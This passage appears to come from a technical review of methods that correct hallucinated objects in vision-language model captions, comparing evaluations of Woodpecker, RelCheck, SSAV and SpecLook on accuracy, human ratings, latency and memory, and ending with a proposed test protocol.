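| MiniGPT-4 | 7.0 → 8.2 | 6.4 → 8.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 5.4 → 5.7 | 6.4 → 6.4 |
| Otter | 7.0 → 8.5 | 6.7 → 8.8 |

On average, detailedness rose by 1.5 points and accuracy by only 0.9, which is odd for a system meant to correct errors. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain in detailedness to the bounding boxes that Woodpecker adds to the text. The boxes may help someone check the caption, but they don't describe anything more in the scene. A box after "fork" could even raise the detailedness score when the image contains no fork.

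The boxes also show which answer is the corrected one. In Yin and colleagues' published example, the original comes first and the correction second, so a judge that favours the second answer would favour Woodpecker. A fairer comparison would remove the boxes and randomise the order. The test was so small because Yin and colleagues had to enter each case by hand through a website with strict usage limits.

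Basak and colleagues asked two engineering students to compare 100 captions of aerial photographs before and after correction by Gemma-4-E4B, one of the smaller models in the study. The students could zoom in on each image.

| Question | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caption less hallucinated? | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Is the correction useful? | 73% | 23% | 4% |

The students agreed closely, with Cohen's kappas of 0.84 and 0.83 on the two questions (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Their answers are the best evidence here that readers would notice the improvement. The harmful 4% also matters, because CHAIR would not detect a correction that removed a real vehicle or broke a sentence.

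But 80% looks too high for a random sample. About half of the test captions have no labelled error, so correction could make only about 50 in 100 less hallucinated. Either the labels miss many errors or, more likely, nearly all of the rated captions were ones the hallucination detector had flagged. In that case, the ratings cover the captions the system changed and leave out the hallucinations it missed in other captions. The students also knew which caption had been corrected.

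Automatic metrics show very different amounts of improvement for the same reviser. CHAIRs fell from 47.89% to 28.25% or 22.81%, depending on whether the reviser was given the image, while ALOHa rose by only about one point and CLIPScore by at most 0.3 points. A person may immediately notice one wrong vehicle in a paragraph, even though the error barely affects CLIPScore.

### Which generators the tests used

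Woodpecker's four generators were all current in 2023, and the 2026 studies mostly use models of about the same age. Patil and colleagues tested RelCheck only on the original LLaVA. They name InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT as the next models to try, but these are also old by 2026. HaloProbe includes a test on a newer model, Qwen3-VL, from 2025.

Old generators are convenient for testing because earlier papers report results for them, but they make many mistakes that newer models don't, which leaves more for correction to fix. The table compares two corrected generators with Qwen3-VL-2B, which Ding and Zhang tested without correction.

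| System | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1 13B, corrected by RelCheck | 87.8% | 85.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, corrected by SSAV | 88.5% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, uncorrected | 92.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% |

These are accuracies on POPE. The comparison is rough because RelCheck's test had only 500 questions per version and SSAV's results are averages over three datasets. Still, a model with two billion parameters scores higher without correction than either older generator does with it. Someone who can choose the generator may therefore gain more by replacing it than by correcting its captions. The gains measured on LLaVA are also a poor guide to how much correction would help a recent model.

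Small tests also make the results harder to apply. SSAV raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MME's existence questions from 190 to 195, while all of its simplified versions stayed at 190. That 5-point difference comes from one question out of 60.

### Time and memory

Wu and colleagues say typical correction pipelines make three to five model calls in sequence. However, delay depends more on model size than on the number of calls. SSAV makes about 13 calls per caption to the small OWL-ViT, but these add only 0.37 seconds and need 0.7 GB of graphics memory, compared with 14 GB for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

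Basak and colleagues' small models are also fast. The first three rows of the table add their published times for detection and rewriting.

| Models | Work | Seconds per caption |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B and Gemma-4-E4B | Detection and rewriting | 0.54 |
| InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | Detection and rewriting | 0.77 |
| InternVL3-8B and GPT-5.2 without the image | Detection and rewriting | 1.12 |
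| GPT-5.4-mini | Detection only | 4.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | Detection only | 5.19 |

InternVL3-1B needs about 5 GB of memory and InternVL3-8B about 19 GB. The smaller revisers need less than 12 GB, so the whole system fits on a computer that a drone can carry. Unlike the GPT models, it also works without the internet. These savings don't account for the resources needed to label captions and fine-tune the hallucination detector.

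Pipelines that combine several large models take much longer. Patil and colleagues took about an hour and a half to run 240 short questions through LLaVA, their Woodpecker-style baseline and RelCheck, or about 22 seconds per question for all three together. A long caption would need more checks than a single question.

A system can save time by using the slow checker only for difficult cases. In SpecLook, Ding and Zhang's system for answering questions about images, a small VLM answers from the whole image, then zooms in on the relevant part and answers again. If the answers agree and the model is at least 98% confident in each, the system stops. Otherwise, it also uses a larger model. SpecLook was 7.7 times as fast as DeepEyes-7B, a VLM that zooms in repeatedly, and more accurate (87.2% against 82.3% on average). Ding and Zhang tested it on questions, but a caption checker could use the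 same method to decide which object mentions need the slow check.

### A test protocol

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a fairly small test:

1. **Collect captions from the intended use.** Take them from the generator that the system will correct, on the kind of images it will describe. Set thresholds and prompts on one part of the sample and keep the rest for the test.
2. **Label every mention.** Two people mark each object as present, absent or unclear before they see the checker's verdicts. They include objects outside the system's vocabulary, and list the important objects that the caption leaves out.
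3. **Count all four outcomes in the final text.** These are real objects kept, real objects removed, hallucinations kept and hallucinations removed. Counting after the rewrite also catches the reviser's mistakes. Record any new objects separately, along with coverage and caption length.
4. **Delete at random.** Remove the same number of mentions with the same reviser, and repeat this several times to see how much the result varies. The system should remove more hallucinations and fewer real objects than the control.
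5. **Ask people to compare the captions.** Hide which version is the corrected one, remove any boxes and randomise the order. Include captions that the system left unchanged, and ask about false statements and missing information separately.
6. **Measure time and cost per caption.** Include every model call, and use captions of realistic length.

The sample has to contain enough hallucinations to measure what share of them the checker accepts. Suppose 200 captions mention ten objects each, and the checker accepts 20% of the hallucinated ones. If 14% of the mentions are hallucinated, the sample has 280 hallucinations, and the margin of error is about five percentage points. If only 3% are, it has 60, and the margin is about ten points. The true margins are somewhat wider, because mistakes in the same image tend to occur together. Ren and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole images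 instead of single mentions when they calculate their confidence intervals.

The developer should also decide before the test how many real objects a caption can acceptably lose for each hallucinated object removed. That number may be high for a caption that helps someone find their medicine, and the labels should then cover medicine bottles especially carefully.
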